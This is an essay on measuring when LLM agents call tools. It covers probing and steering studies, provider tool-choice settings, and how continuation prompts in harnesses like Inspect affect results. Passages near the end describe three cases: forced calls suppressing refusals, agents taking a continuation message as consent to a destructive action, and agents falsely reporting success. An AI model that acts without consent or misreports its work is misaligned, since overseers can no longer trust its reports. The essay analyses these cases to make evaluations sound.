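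Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six Qwen3 and Llama models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing code, each at three levels of difficulty. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it, and trained a probe to predict this from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. Within a single difficulty level, the figure was still at least 83%, so the probe was detecting more than the difficulty level.

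Sun and colleagues tested models that called tools too often by default. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. But when the researchers told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the two Llama models nearly stopped making calls. They wrote that they were going to use a tool but never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. This is unusually clear evidence that changing the prompt can cause models to often announce a tool call and then not make it, though some of these responses may have contained malformed calls.

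### Changing the decision

Researchers can learn more about causes by changing the prompt or the model's hidden states and seeing whether the model still calls its tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of coding prompts for Qwen3-8B that differed in a single verb. The model called its tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect. For 300 of the pairs, they subtracted one prompt's hidden state from the other's at a single layer, then averaged the differences to get what they call a tool-call vector. On the other 200 pairs, adding the vector made the model call its tool on every "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write"-type prompt.

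They also tested the effect of removing parts of the scaffold, their term for the fixed part of the prompt. It contains instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template showing how to format a call. With the full scaffold and a neutrally worded request, the average probability that the model would begin with a tool call was 0.85. A request for analysis reduced it to 0.004. Without the format template, the probability was below one in a million even for neutral requests. With only the template, it was close to 1 whatever the request.

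Gong and colleagues conclude that the scaffold creates a tendency to call tools, which the wording of a request can suppress. They tested this by switching off five internal features that work against calling. The model then called tools on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from zero. They found the same general pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although in Granite the vector transferred poorly to new kinds of request.

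An evaluator can use this result without inspecting the model's internals. The evaluator can check for a serving fault that drops the format template, which would make a capable model look as if it never calls tools. The task's wording is just as easy to test. An agent asked to "explain how to fix `parse_date`" may explain the fix instead of calling a tool, and changing the verb will show whether the wording is the reason.

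All three studies find information relevant to the call in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They also agree that a model may not call a suitable tool even when the task calls for one. Cheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues show this by measuring whether a tool was needed. Gong and colleagues did not measure need, and a request to discuss code arguably calls for text anyway, but their results show how strongly wording and format can affect whether the model calls a tool.

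The studies differ on how readily models call tools. Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on only 19% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems. In Sun and colleagues' study, each model, including Llama-3.1-8B, made at least 2,100 calls over 2,250 tasks. The difference in scaffolds could explain much of the gap if Gong and colleagues are right, but the tasks also differed.

### What a probe shows about a cause

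A probe can predict when a model needs a tool without detecting a representation of that need, because it can use anything in the hidden state that tends to accompany need. For instance, a probe could do well on arithmetic by detecting the number of digits, since longer multiplications are more likely to need a tool. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that surface features reveal difficulty much more in arithmetic problems than in factual questions, where their need probe did worse.

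The way they trace errors also favours their conclusion. They train the need probe on the correct answers, so it learns to match the true need as often as possible. Whenever the probe is right and the model acts wrongly, the method attributes the error to the step from recognition to action. With a more accurate probe, the method would attribute even more errors to that step, even if the model never used the information the probe found.

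The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they might seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity near zero means only that the directions are unrelated. The models' calls also bore little relation to their needs. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the correlation between needing the calculator and calling it, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.15. Probes trained on two labels this weakly related will probably point in different directions, so the geometry adds little to what the model's behavior already shows.

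Interventions provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues took questions where the model had made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool, and pushed its hidden states along the call probe's direction. This corrected the decision in 94.5–100% of arithmetic cases and 66.2–99.1% of TruthfulQA cases, so the direction affects whether the model makes a call. They did not run this test with the need probe, and they say its result "remains correlational".

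They used the need probe to control the model, forcing a call when the probe predicted need and blocking one when it did not. On questions not used to train the probe, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's mismatch on arithmetic from 37.8% to 14.8%, and Qwen3-8B's on TruthfulQA from 30.5% to 19.9%. Sun and colleagues used a gentler method, starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." Averaged over their six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The hidden state therefore contains information about need that an outside program can use. It is still an open question whether the missing calls happened because the model had that information and failed to act on it.

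### Asking the model first

Asking the model whether it needs a tool would take much less work, but the question changes what the model does. Cheng and colleagues tested this by asking each model for a "yes" or "no" on whether it needed a tool before it answered the original question. The decision to call a tool changed on 18.2–49.3% of arithmetic problems and 20.9–34.6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with runs without this step. Qwen3-8B changed the most, on arithmetic.

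The answers also correlated poorly with real need, with coefficients from −0.04 to 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every TruthfulQA question, so no correlation could be calculated there. The answers matched the model's next action much better. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, the model acted against its own answer less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B never did on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with an answer once it is part of the conversation. An evaluator who asks first may therefore see the model do what it said, but learn little about what it would have done unasked. An evaluator who still wants to ask should do so in a copy of the run, so that the answer can't affect the original.

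### From one decision to a long run

Most of this evidence concerns a single decision, made just after the request by an open-weight model with at most 70 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues came closest to testing a longer run when they applied the tool-call vector in the middle of simulated telecom support conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark. The conversations were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, while a random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. The vector still works in these conversations, but less reliably than on the short coding prompts, where it changed every decision.

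Cheng and colleagues count a tool as needed when a model cannot answer without it. By that definition, nearly every step of a long coding run like the leap-year task needs a tool, because no model can run a test suite or edit a file from memory. A model that writes "I will now run the tests" and then stops has stated the need, so something else must explain the missing call, and the need probe was not designed to find it. Late in a run, the model also has to judge whether another call is worth making, which is a question for measurements of persistence.

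Frontier models in 2026 may also decide whether to call a tool in a different way. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so that its first token would show whether it was making a call. A model that reasons at length may decide partway through, and it can fail in ways that a probe at the end of the prompt would miss, as when Kimi K2.5 stopped writing mid-thought. Scaffolds and wording plausibly affect frontier models too, but these three studies did not test any frontier models, and outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of closed models to check.

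An evaluator can test possible causes even with a closed model by saving the conversation up to the missing call and requesting the next response many times, first with nothing changed and then with one change, such as another host, a clearer description of the call format or a different verb in the task. If the call is missing in 20 of 50 unchanged replays but in only 2 of 50 with a clearer format description, the original description is a likely cause, and the evaluator can fix it without knowing what happened inside the model.

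## Requiring a tool call through the model's interface

If a model often announces a tool call and then stops without making it, an evaluator can prevent this with the request's tool-choice setting, which controls whether the response may, must or must not contain a call. Requiring a call prevents early text replies, but the log then no longer shows whether the model would have made those calls without being required to.

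### The four settings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the same four options under different names. The table is based on OpenAI's *Function calling*, Anthropic's guide to defining tools and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to call a tool | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| The model must call a tool but chooses which | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
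| The model must call a named tool | `function`, with a name | `tool`, with a name | `ANY`, with one allowed name |
| The model may not call any tool | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

When a request includes tools, the default is normally to let the model decide whether to call one. Google also has a mode called `VALIDATED`, which becomes the default when a request combines the developer's tools with Google's built-in ones or with structured output. This mode still lets the model reply in text instead of calling a tool, but it ensures that any call the model makes fits the tool's schema, the formal description of the tool's arguments.

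The providers differ on which calls a model can make when a specific tool is required. OpenAI defines the requirement as exactly one call to the named function. With Anthropic, the model must call the named tool but can call others alongside it. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated for Claude Haiku 5.5, required the model to call a sentiment tool for a tweet about adopting cats. The model called that tool, then a calculator to add four and two.

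Forbidding tool calls can make a log misleading. By default, vLLM, an open-source serving program, still lists the tools in the prompt when `tool_choice` is set to `none`. A model may then write "I will now run the tests" even though it can't make the call. The log should record the setting for each request so that readers don't blame the model for the missing call.

### Which models accept a required call

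Anthropic restricts required tool calls the most. According to its guide, `any` and `tool` return an error when the request turns on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it responds. According to Albert's tutorial, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reject both settings altogether, while Haiku 5.5 accepts them.

A new version of a model can introduce the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5 accepted all four settings, but Fable 5.1 accepts only `auto` and `none`. LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests between providers' formats, says this is because thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and a forced call would skip it. "Always on" means that developers can't switch thinking off, though the model still decides when and how much to think. LiteLLM's reason can't be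 the whole explanation, because thinking is also always on in Fable 5. Anthropic may have decided to stop letting developers skip the thinking.

LiteLLM converts OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`, so a harness that worked with Fable 5 can get errors from Fable 5.1 even if its own code hasn't changed. If the harness then retries with `auto`, it silently turns a run that required a tool call into one where the model can choose whether to make one.

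For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends leaving the setting at `auto` and telling the model to call a particular tool. If the requirement comes from the application, the developer can add a system message after the user's latest message, telling the model to start with the call and not to reply with only text. Anthropic also suggests turning on strict mode, which makes the arguments match the schema but doesn't make the model call the tool. The model can still not make the call, so the share of responses with a call measures how well it follows the instruction and doesn't show what it would do without that instruction.

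OpenAI's section on tool choice lists no similar restriction for reasoning models. But OpenAI requires tool calls with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to go through its Responses interface, so a harness built on the Chat Completions interface has to change before it can test them with tools. Google warns that `ANY` may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and suggests shortening names, reducing nesting or offering fewer tools. An evaluator who makes these changes should also make them in the free runs, so that the two kinds of run differ only in whether a tool call is required.

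### How the interface enforces the requirement

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the serving program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The program can require a tool call by blocking every token that could not be part of one. According to AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, which covers vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, the program derives a grammar from the tools' schemas, uses it to find which tokens are allowed at each position, and masks the rest before drawing.

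If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over every s in A.

At each position, every token that can't continue a valid tool call gets a probability of zero, so the finished response has to be a call with arguments of the right form.

vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that vLLM enforces both required and named calls in this way. Under `auto`, the model writes freely, and vLLM looks for calls in the resulting text. The guarantee covers only the form of the call: vLLM promises one that software can parse, "not a high-quality one". It recommends describing the expected format in the prompt as well, so that what the model is inclined to write agrees with what the mask allows.

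Anthropic uses a different method, called prefilling, in which its interface writes the beginning of the model's response and the model continues from there. The prefilled text commits the response to a tool call, so the model can't begin with an explanation, even if the user asks for one. This may be why forced calls can't be used with thinking. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud service, states that neither prefilled responses nor forced calls can be used when thinking is on.

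### Why the call rate loses its meaning

Suppose that after editing `dates.py` in the leap-year task, a model has a 20% chance of running the tests, a 10% chance of submitting, and a 70% chance of writing a closing message. For simplicity, assume the first token settles which of these happens. A mask that excludes text replies removes the 70% and divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.30.

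| Next action | Model decides | Call required |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 20% | 67% |
| Submit | 10% | 33% |
| Reply in text only | 70% | 0% |
| Any tool call | 30% | 100% |

When the interface requires a tool call, a model that would otherwise call a tool 95% of the time does so 100% of the time. Qwen3-8B would also reach 100% on the analysis requests that Gong and colleagues gave it, even though its probability of beginning with a call was otherwise 0.004. The observed rate therefore doesn't show how often either model would have chosen to call a tool.

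Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's natural rate of tool calls is 30% or 90%, and sees calls in all ten of ten independent responses. If the model was free to reply in text, this result is (0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely at 90% as at 30%. If the setting required a call, the model would make ten calls at either rate, so the result doesn't help the evaluator tell which rate is correct.

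The table also shows that the model is still twice as likely to run the tests as to submit after the mask is applied. But even this ratio is unreliable in practice, because models often write a sentence before making a call. The mask blocks any response that starts with a text token, including one that would have begun "I'll run the tests" and then made the call. If the model usually introduces test runs this way but submits without comment, the requirement will make it submit too often.

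### What else the setting changes

Requiring a call also changes how the software handles malformed calls. Under `auto`, vLLM extracts calls from free text, so their arguments may be malformed or break the schema. Under `required`, it enforces the schema. A model that always tries to call its tool but often gets the format wrong would therefore seem more inclined to call tools in the required-call run. The same could happen if the parser misses well-formed calls in free text.

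The evaluator can reduce this difference by enforcing the schema in the free runs as well. In vLLM, the evaluator can set `strict: true` on at least one tool, if the parser for that model supports it. Google's `VALIDATED` mode does the same. When the developer leaves strict mode unset, OpenAI's Responses interface applies it where it can, while Chat Completions leaves it off. An evaluator who moves from Chat Completions to Responses could therefore see fewer malformed calls without any change in the model.

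### Runs that cannot end

If every request requires a tool call and there is no submit tool, the model has no way to finish. Once the tests pass in the leap-year task, it might rerun them or reread `dates.py`, and the next request will require another call. Developers have reported agents that loop endlessly this way.

A submit tool normally prevents this, but requiring a different tool by name can make the submit tool unreachable. If the harness requires the command tool at every step on OpenAI's interface, the model cannot call any other tool. The harness then needs its own rule for ending the run, such as stopping when the tests pass or at a step limit.

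The setting applies to one request at a time, so the harness can also require the first call and then switch to `auto`. This ensures that the agent starts work but leaves it free to stop afterwards. The evaluator should report that the model was free to stop only from the second response onward. On Anthropic's interface, changing the setting invalidates the cached messages, so the service must process them again.

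### Lost explanations and lost reasoning

Requiring a tool call can remove the text that an evaluator would use to understand the model's behavior. If the model never writes before it calls a tool, the evaluator can't measure how often it announces a call and then doesn't make it. Coders using Yang and colleagues' labels would also have to mark more calls as actions without declared intent, even though the setting prevented the model from declaring any. Anthropic says testing shows the missing text should not reduce performance, but it gives no figures.

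Requiring a tool call can also eliminate the model's private reasoning. Albert gave Haiku 5.5 a calculator and a tool for recording sentiment scores, then sent it a tweet from someone excited about a meal they had made. With `auto`, the model generated 159 tokens of reasoning, which included the point that the user had not asked for sentiment analysis. It then replied in text with a question about what the meal was. When Albert required the sentiment tool, the model used no reasoning tokens and recorded a positive score of 0.95.

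The tweet about cats followed the same pattern, with 73 reasoning tokens under `auto` and none when Albert required the sentiment tool. These are single responses from one model, and the tutorial warns that Haiku 5.5 may sometimes think before a call. But in both cases, the missing reasoning was about whether to use a tool, which an evaluator studying that decision would want to read.

### Filler calls and lost questions

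The model may also make a call only to satisfy the requirement. A coding agent with nothing left to do might run `echo "Done"`. A simple count of steps would treat this as continued work, so an evaluator should check whether each call could have given the model new information or changed anything. Filler calls can also do harm, and the model has no harmless option if every available tool sends, edits or deletes something.

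A model that needs more information has a similar problem, because it can't ask for it in text. The agent in Educated Guesswork, for example, could ask which room the user meant. But if a call is required and the thermometer is the only tool, the model has to supply a room even if it doesn't know which one. An evaluator could then mistake a guess forced by the setting for a habit of making things up.

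Giving the model a tool for sending messages solves much of this. Albert built a customer-service agent that had to call either a messaging tool or a tool for looking up customers. When a user asked for help with an order but gave no username, the agent used the messaging tool to ask for it, then looked up the customer once the user replied with it. When a user sent random letters, the agent texted back that it had not understood. An unattended evaluation would also need a simulated user to answer the agent's questions.

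### Refusals

A model normally refuses in words by replying without a tool call, so requiring a call also removes this option. In a 2024 benchmark, most of the models that supported required calls refused less often when a call was required. The finding may not hold for newer models, and nobody can repeat the test directly on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.1, because they reject the setting that requires a call.

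Requiring a tool call can reduce refusals without making the model more willing to do harm. In the extreme case, an evaluator could require a named tool that pays a bribe. Every model that accepts the setting would then call it, so the result would not measure the models' judgment. With a less restrictive requirement, a model can still refuse by entering its objection as the answer in the submit tool or by using a messaging tool. A scorer that counts every call as compliance will miss these refusals, so it needs to check the arguments of each call.

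Requiring a tool call can also hide a model's disagreement. Bonás and colleagues found sessions in *Lumen-bench* where a model objected to a harmful request while making the call that carried it out. If the interface prefills the call, the model can't state its objection first, and the log may show only the harmful action.

### When to require a call

Requiring a call makes sense when the evaluator wants to test the arguments a model supplies. Suppose an evaluation contains 200 weather questions, and the evaluator wants to know how often the model passes the right city to the weather tool. If the call is optional, the model may answer 60 of the questions in text. The score would then cover only 140 questions, which could be easier or harder than the other 60. Requiring the weather tool by name produces arguments for all 200. The score will also depend on how well the model guesses, unless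 every question contains the information the tool needs.

Requiring a tool call can also help test capability, because it shows what a model achieves when it can't stop with a text reply. The test should include a submit tool and a way to send messages, and the evaluator should check that the requirement doesn't make the model perform worse. If a model reasons before its calls in a free run but not in a required-call run, it may make poorer decisions, and its score could understate its ability. For models that stop reasoning under the setting or don't support it, a continuation message may be better because it leaves the interface set to `auto`.

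Requiring a tool call is the wrong setting for testing whether a model would act, such as whether it would search before answering, ask before deleting a file, refuse a harmful request or keep working on an unfinished task. In each case, the evaluator needs to count replies without a tool call as one of the outcomes.

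## Telling the model to continue when it stops

A harness can keep a model working by telling it to continue, while leaving the tool-choice setting on `auto` so that the model can still reply in text. The mildest method is an instruction at the start of the run. A continuation message is stronger because it reaches the model just after it has stopped. The harness can also use a second model to determine whether the agent should continue, so the agent no longer fully controls when it stops. Each method changes what the evaluator can learn from the point at which the model stops.

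### Instructions at the start

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model from April 2025, recommends putting three reminders in every agent prompt. The persistence reminder tells the model to keep going until it has resolved the user's query. The second tells it to read files rather than guess what they contain, and the third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together they raised GPT-4.1's score by "close to 20%" in OpenAI's internal runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

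OpenAI doesn't report how much of the 20% gain came from the persistence reminder. It says that planning raised the pass rate by 4%, but we can't simply attribute the other 16% to persistence, because the reminder about reading files may have helped too and the effects may overlap. It's also unclear whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that is the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 46% for a relative gain or 35% for a gain in percentage points.

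The full prompt behind OpenAI's highest score also tells the model that if it says it is going to make a tool call, it must "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". In OpenAI's example, GPT-4.1 receives a bug report that says little more than "Typerror...", writes a plan that ends with a proposal to list the project's files, and makes that call in the same response. The rule suggests that OpenAI had seen models announce calls without making them often enough to address the problem in the prompt. We can't tell from this example whether the rule helped, because there is no matching run without it.

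OpenAI has changed its advice repeatedly since then. The table covers OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* and *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*. Progress messages, which OpenAI also calls preambles, are updates to the user, written between tool calls, on what the model is doing.

| Model | Advice on continuing | Advice on progress messages |
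|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | For more persistence, tell the model never to stop because it is uncertain | The model writes them by default, and the prompt can adjust them |
| GPT-5-Codex | Keep the prompt minimal | Don't ask for them, because the model will stop early |
| GPT-5.1 | Tell the model to carry the task through, because it may stop too soon on long tasks | Ask for one at least every six steps or eight tool calls |
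| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tell the model to carry the task through, but to stop if it is looping without progress | Remove requests for them, because the model may stop abruptly |
| GPT-5.5 | Tell the model when it has enough evidence to stop | On longer tasks, ask for a short one before the first call |

The warnings for the Codex models, which OpenAI tuned for coding, matter because a request for progress messages looks harmless. OpenAI doesn't explain the early stops, but one plausible reason is that GPT-5-Codex usually writes to the user only when it is finishing its turn. A request for updates could then lead it to end its turn with an announcement and no tool call, as in the free run of the leap-year task.

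OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* gives inconsistent advice for GPT-5.3-Codex. It tells developers to remove all requests for upfront plans and status updates, then says they can prompt for updates from this version onward. A developer who wants updates should compare how often the model stops early with and without the request.

Evaluators may not notice that they are asking a model to describe its actions before taking them, because the request can be in a harness's default prompt. The default prompt for Inspect's standard agent tells the model to reason before it acts and to describe the tool calls it will use. If a model tends to end its turn after writing text, this line could cause some of the stops after which Inspect's continuation message has to get the model going again. Evaluators can replace or remove the default prompt, so they can test this by running the same tasks without the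 line.

### What a persistence instruction changes

Telling a model to continue can also stop it from asking questions it should ask. OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-5 tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption and continue, rather than ask the user to confirm it. This suits an unattended evaluation, where nobody will answer, but it is a poor rule for an agent that can spend money or delete files. OpenAI advises developers to make the model more likely to ask before a payment than before a search.

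OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives a narrower instruction. The model should take any authorized next step itself, and stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. In an evaluation, this would let the model ask for information without ending the run.

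Stronger instructions can also cause mistakes. OpenAI warns in its GPT-4.1 guide that a model told to call a tool before responding may invent the inputs or leave them empty if it lacks information. OpenAI suggests also telling the model to ask for the information it needs. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used to prompt models to be thorough and make additional tool calls. This worked well with older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks that it could have done without searching. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

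An evaluator who gives every model the same instruction to persist may therefore help one model and make another keep going when it should stop. The evaluator could instead use each developer's recommended prompt, but then the prompts would differ as well as the models. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator publishes the prompts.

For evaluations of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI recommends asking for more autonomy or a "non-interactive" mode, but adds that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. The product may not contain the instruction used in the evaluation, and the run is suited to predicting the product's behavior only if it does. The run also isn't strictly a free run, because the prompt tells the model to continue, although the harness still ends the run at the first reply without a tool call.

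### When the model ignores the instruction

Some models make no tool calls even when directly told to. Li, Lou and Li (2026) needed models that search many times for *IntentKV*, a study of how to reduce the memory that long agent runs use. They tried open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of documents. Three Qwen models averaged 3.3 tool calls per question in a small trial. Several others made none, including Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

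Li and colleagues tried stronger prompts on these two models, using three of the questions. One said the model must search before answering, one gave it the persona of a web research agent, and one told it to begin with a tool call. Mistral-Small made no calls under any of them. With randomness turned off, it repeated a blank answer form; with some randomness, it produced an apology and still didn't search. It did produce a correctly formatted call for a short factual question in a separate test, so the problem wasn't just an inability to write one. Hermes-3's best result across seven configurations was a single call on one of the three questions, and the prompt saying it must search produced none. Li and colleagues labelled Hermes-3 "Forced-only".

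Three questions establish very little. A model that searches on half of such questions has a one-in-eight chance of making no call on three of them. Using the usual 95% limit, no calls on three questions is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Trying more prompts on the same three questions doesn't show how the model would do on others. For Hermes-3, one question out of three gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%, and even that is too favorable because the result is from the best of seven configurations. The test shows that orders to search can fail on particular questions, but not how often they fail. The unfilled form might also result from a remaining fault in the prompt or the serving software, although Li and colleagues had already fixed one such fault for Mistral-Small.

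Li and colleagues left both models out of their main comparison, arguing that runs under forcing prompts would measure the strength of the prompt rather than the model's own ability. On a second benchmark, FRAMES, they accepted forced runs because they wanted long conversations to compress. An unconstrained agent answered about 30% of the questions in one turn, so they required at least three searches and the reading of at least one full document before an answer. Runs then averaged about seven to nine rounds. Forcing is reasonable for a test of memory use, but the number of rounds doesn't measure how long the models would have searched on their own.

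### Inspect's continuation message

When a model stops, its opening instructions may be thousands of tokens back, but a continuation message is the last thing it reads before it responds again. Inspect's default continuation message, sent as a user message, asks the model to "proceed to the next step using your best judgement", or to call `submit()` with its final answer if it believes it has completed the task.

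The `on_continue` option changes what happens when the model stops. It accepts a message or a function, and a function can set the next step based on the conversation.

| Value of `on_continue` | What Inspect does |
|---|---|
| `None`, the default | Adds the default message after a response without a tool call |
| Text | Adds that text instead, also only after a response without a tool call |
| A function that returns `True` | Continues without adding a message |
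| A function that returns `False` | Ends the run |
| A function that returns text | Adds the text, even if the response did contain a tool call |
| A function that returns an `AgentState` | Continues from the returned state, which can contain an edited conversation |

The function is easy to get wrong. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* explains that Inspect calls it on every pass through the loop, so if it always returns "Please continue", the model receives that message after every step, even when it is working normally. To reproduce the default behavior, the function has to return `True` when the last response contained a tool call.

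The default rule doesn't count the messages it sends telling the model to continue. A model that answers each one with text instead of a tool call will keep going until it fills its context window or reaches another limit. The log could then show a run that used its whole budget even though the model stopped making tool calls early on.

If an evaluator disables the submit tool, Inspect by default ends the run at the first reply without a tool call, which turns a prompted run into a free run. The evaluator might disable it, for example, because the task is scored from the edited files and needs no final answer. In the invented figures for the leap-year task, this would lower the score from 97% to 70%, and someone comparing the two results might blame the model for the drop.

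An evaluator can avoid this by setting the stopping rule separately. For a free run that keeps the submit tool, the function should return `False` after a response without a tool call and `True` after any other response. For a prompted run without a submit tool, the function can send messages, but it must eventually return `False` because the model has no tool for ending the run.

In Inspect's "deep agent", which hands parts of a task to subagents, `on_continue` applies only to the top-level agent. Turning off continuation messages at the top doesn't show what happens when a subagent stops, so the evaluator should check the subagents' transcripts too.

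### Is a missing call an oversight?

UK AISI says that a missing tool call is "typically an oversight" and that the model simply needs encouragement. This fits the leap-year run, where the model names the next action, has the tool and only needs another turn. It also fits UK AISI's example of a model that talks about calling `submit()` without calling it. But UK AISI gives no figures, and a model can reply without a tool call for several other reasons.

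A model that stops may be asking a question before it acts, which explained many of the missing calls in Tang and colleagues' study. Inspect's message tells it to use its "best judgement", which in practice means guessing. Guessing may still raise the score, as permission to use defaults did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Inspect's wording probably gives similar permission, even when the agent should have waited for an answer.

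The model may also stop because it is refusing. Inspect can retry refusals, but this option is off by default in the standard agent and detects only the stop reason `content_filter`, so it misses refusals the model writes in prose. A model that refuses this way receives the same instruction to proceed as one that forgot to call a tool, even though it has just declined to do so. If it then complies, an evaluator who scores only the outcome will miss the refusal.

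Some models stop to wait for the user. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This can be good behavior in a chat, but it looks like a failure in an unattended run. The same is true of the qwen3.7-max run that ended with "Ready for your next instruction". Calling these stops oversights assumes the model's context made clear that it was supposed to work alone.

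An evaluator can test whether the model stopped because it forgot to make a tool call by replaying the conversation from the text-only reply, adding only the word "Continue" in some replays and Inspect's full message in others. If the model usually makes the announced call after "Continue", forgetting is a good explanation. If it repeats its question after "Continue" but acts after the full message, it probably acted because that message permits it to use its judgment. If it restates a refusal after both messages, forgetting does not explain why it stopped.

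### What the message tells the model

A continuation message gives the model information that it wouldn't have in a free run. Among other things, it suggests that the task is unfinished. Inspect sends the same message whether the file is fixed or broken, but the phrase "the next step" implies that work remains. A model that has done everything may submit, or it may look for more to do and damage a correct solution. Copilot's autopilot mode tells the model outright that it hasn't finished, although the program has detected only that the model hasn't called `task_complete`.

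Because the message to continue comes as a user message, the model may also reasonably believe that a person has read its last reply. If an agent writes, "I could free some space by deleting the old logs. Shall I?" and then receives a message to proceed, it may take this as consent, even though no person saw the question. An evaluation of whether agents get permission before destructive actions should therefore not send Inspect's default message after the agent asks a question.

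Finally, the model learns from the message that stopping didn't end the run and that it may try again. After one such message, it can expect another, so its second stop isn't the same kind of evidence as its first. Even the first stop may differ from a stop in a free run, because the prompt already includes an instruction to finish by calling `submit()`.

Telling a model that its answer was wrong gives it much more information. Inspect does this when an evaluator allows several attempts, although the default is one. If a model has an independent 40% chance of being right each time, three attempts raise its chance of success to

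1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

A continuation message doesn't reveal the score, so evaluators shouldn't treat the two as the same kind of help.

More neutral wording can reduce some of these effects. For example, the harness could send, "This is an automatic message. Your last response contained no tool call. You may continue, or call `submit()` to finish." This doesn't imply that work remains or that a person has approved anything, but any such message still gives the model another chance. The evaluator should publish the exact text, since small differences in wording can change what the model does next.

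### A second model that decides

A fixed message treats every reply without a tool call the same way. A second model can instead read the reply first and decide whether the agent should continue or the user should respond. If the reply is "I will now run the tests", the agent should continue, and if it is "Which room do you mean?", the user should respond.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a next-speaker check that decides whether the user or the model should speak next. This lets an agent that has stopped partway through its work continue without the user typing anything. The setting `model.skipNextSpeakerCheck` turns the check off.

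Google has changed the default. Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration*, which describes changes in September 2025 as upcoming, gives it as `false`, so the check runs. The later *Gemini CLI configuration*, which lists models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives it as `true`, so the check doesn't run. Neither version gives the date of the change, which could have been in 2025 or 2026. If an evaluator reports only "Gemini CLI with default settings", readers can't tell whether the check was on. They would also need the version number and the value of the setting.

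The second model can continue a finished run or end an unfinished one by mistake. Suppose an agent stops with a text reply in 100 runs, of which 70 are finished and 30 are not. If the second model correctly labels 27 of the unfinished runs and wrongly labels 7 of the finished ones as unfinished, 34 runs continue, about one in five of which were already finished. A fixed continuation message would continue all 100 runs, including the 70 finished ones. The second model avoids 63 of those 70 unnecessary messages but lets three unfinished runs end.

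The second model may also repeat its errors. If it mistakenly asks the agent to continue and the agent answers "The work is complete", it may make the same mistake again. The later Gemini CLI settings leave the number of turns in a session unlimited by default, but they also turn on automatic detection of infinite loops. An evaluator who builds a similar check should include some limit, because two models can otherwise keep each other going after the task is done.

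Reading the conversation also doesn't reveal whether the work is correct. If the agent writes "The leap-year bug is fixed" after its broken edit, the second model has little reason to continue the run unless it notices the missing import. The harness in Wang and colleagues' experiment could check the task itself, but a second model that sees only the conversation will do better when the agent announces a tool call and doesn't make it than when the agent falsely reports success.

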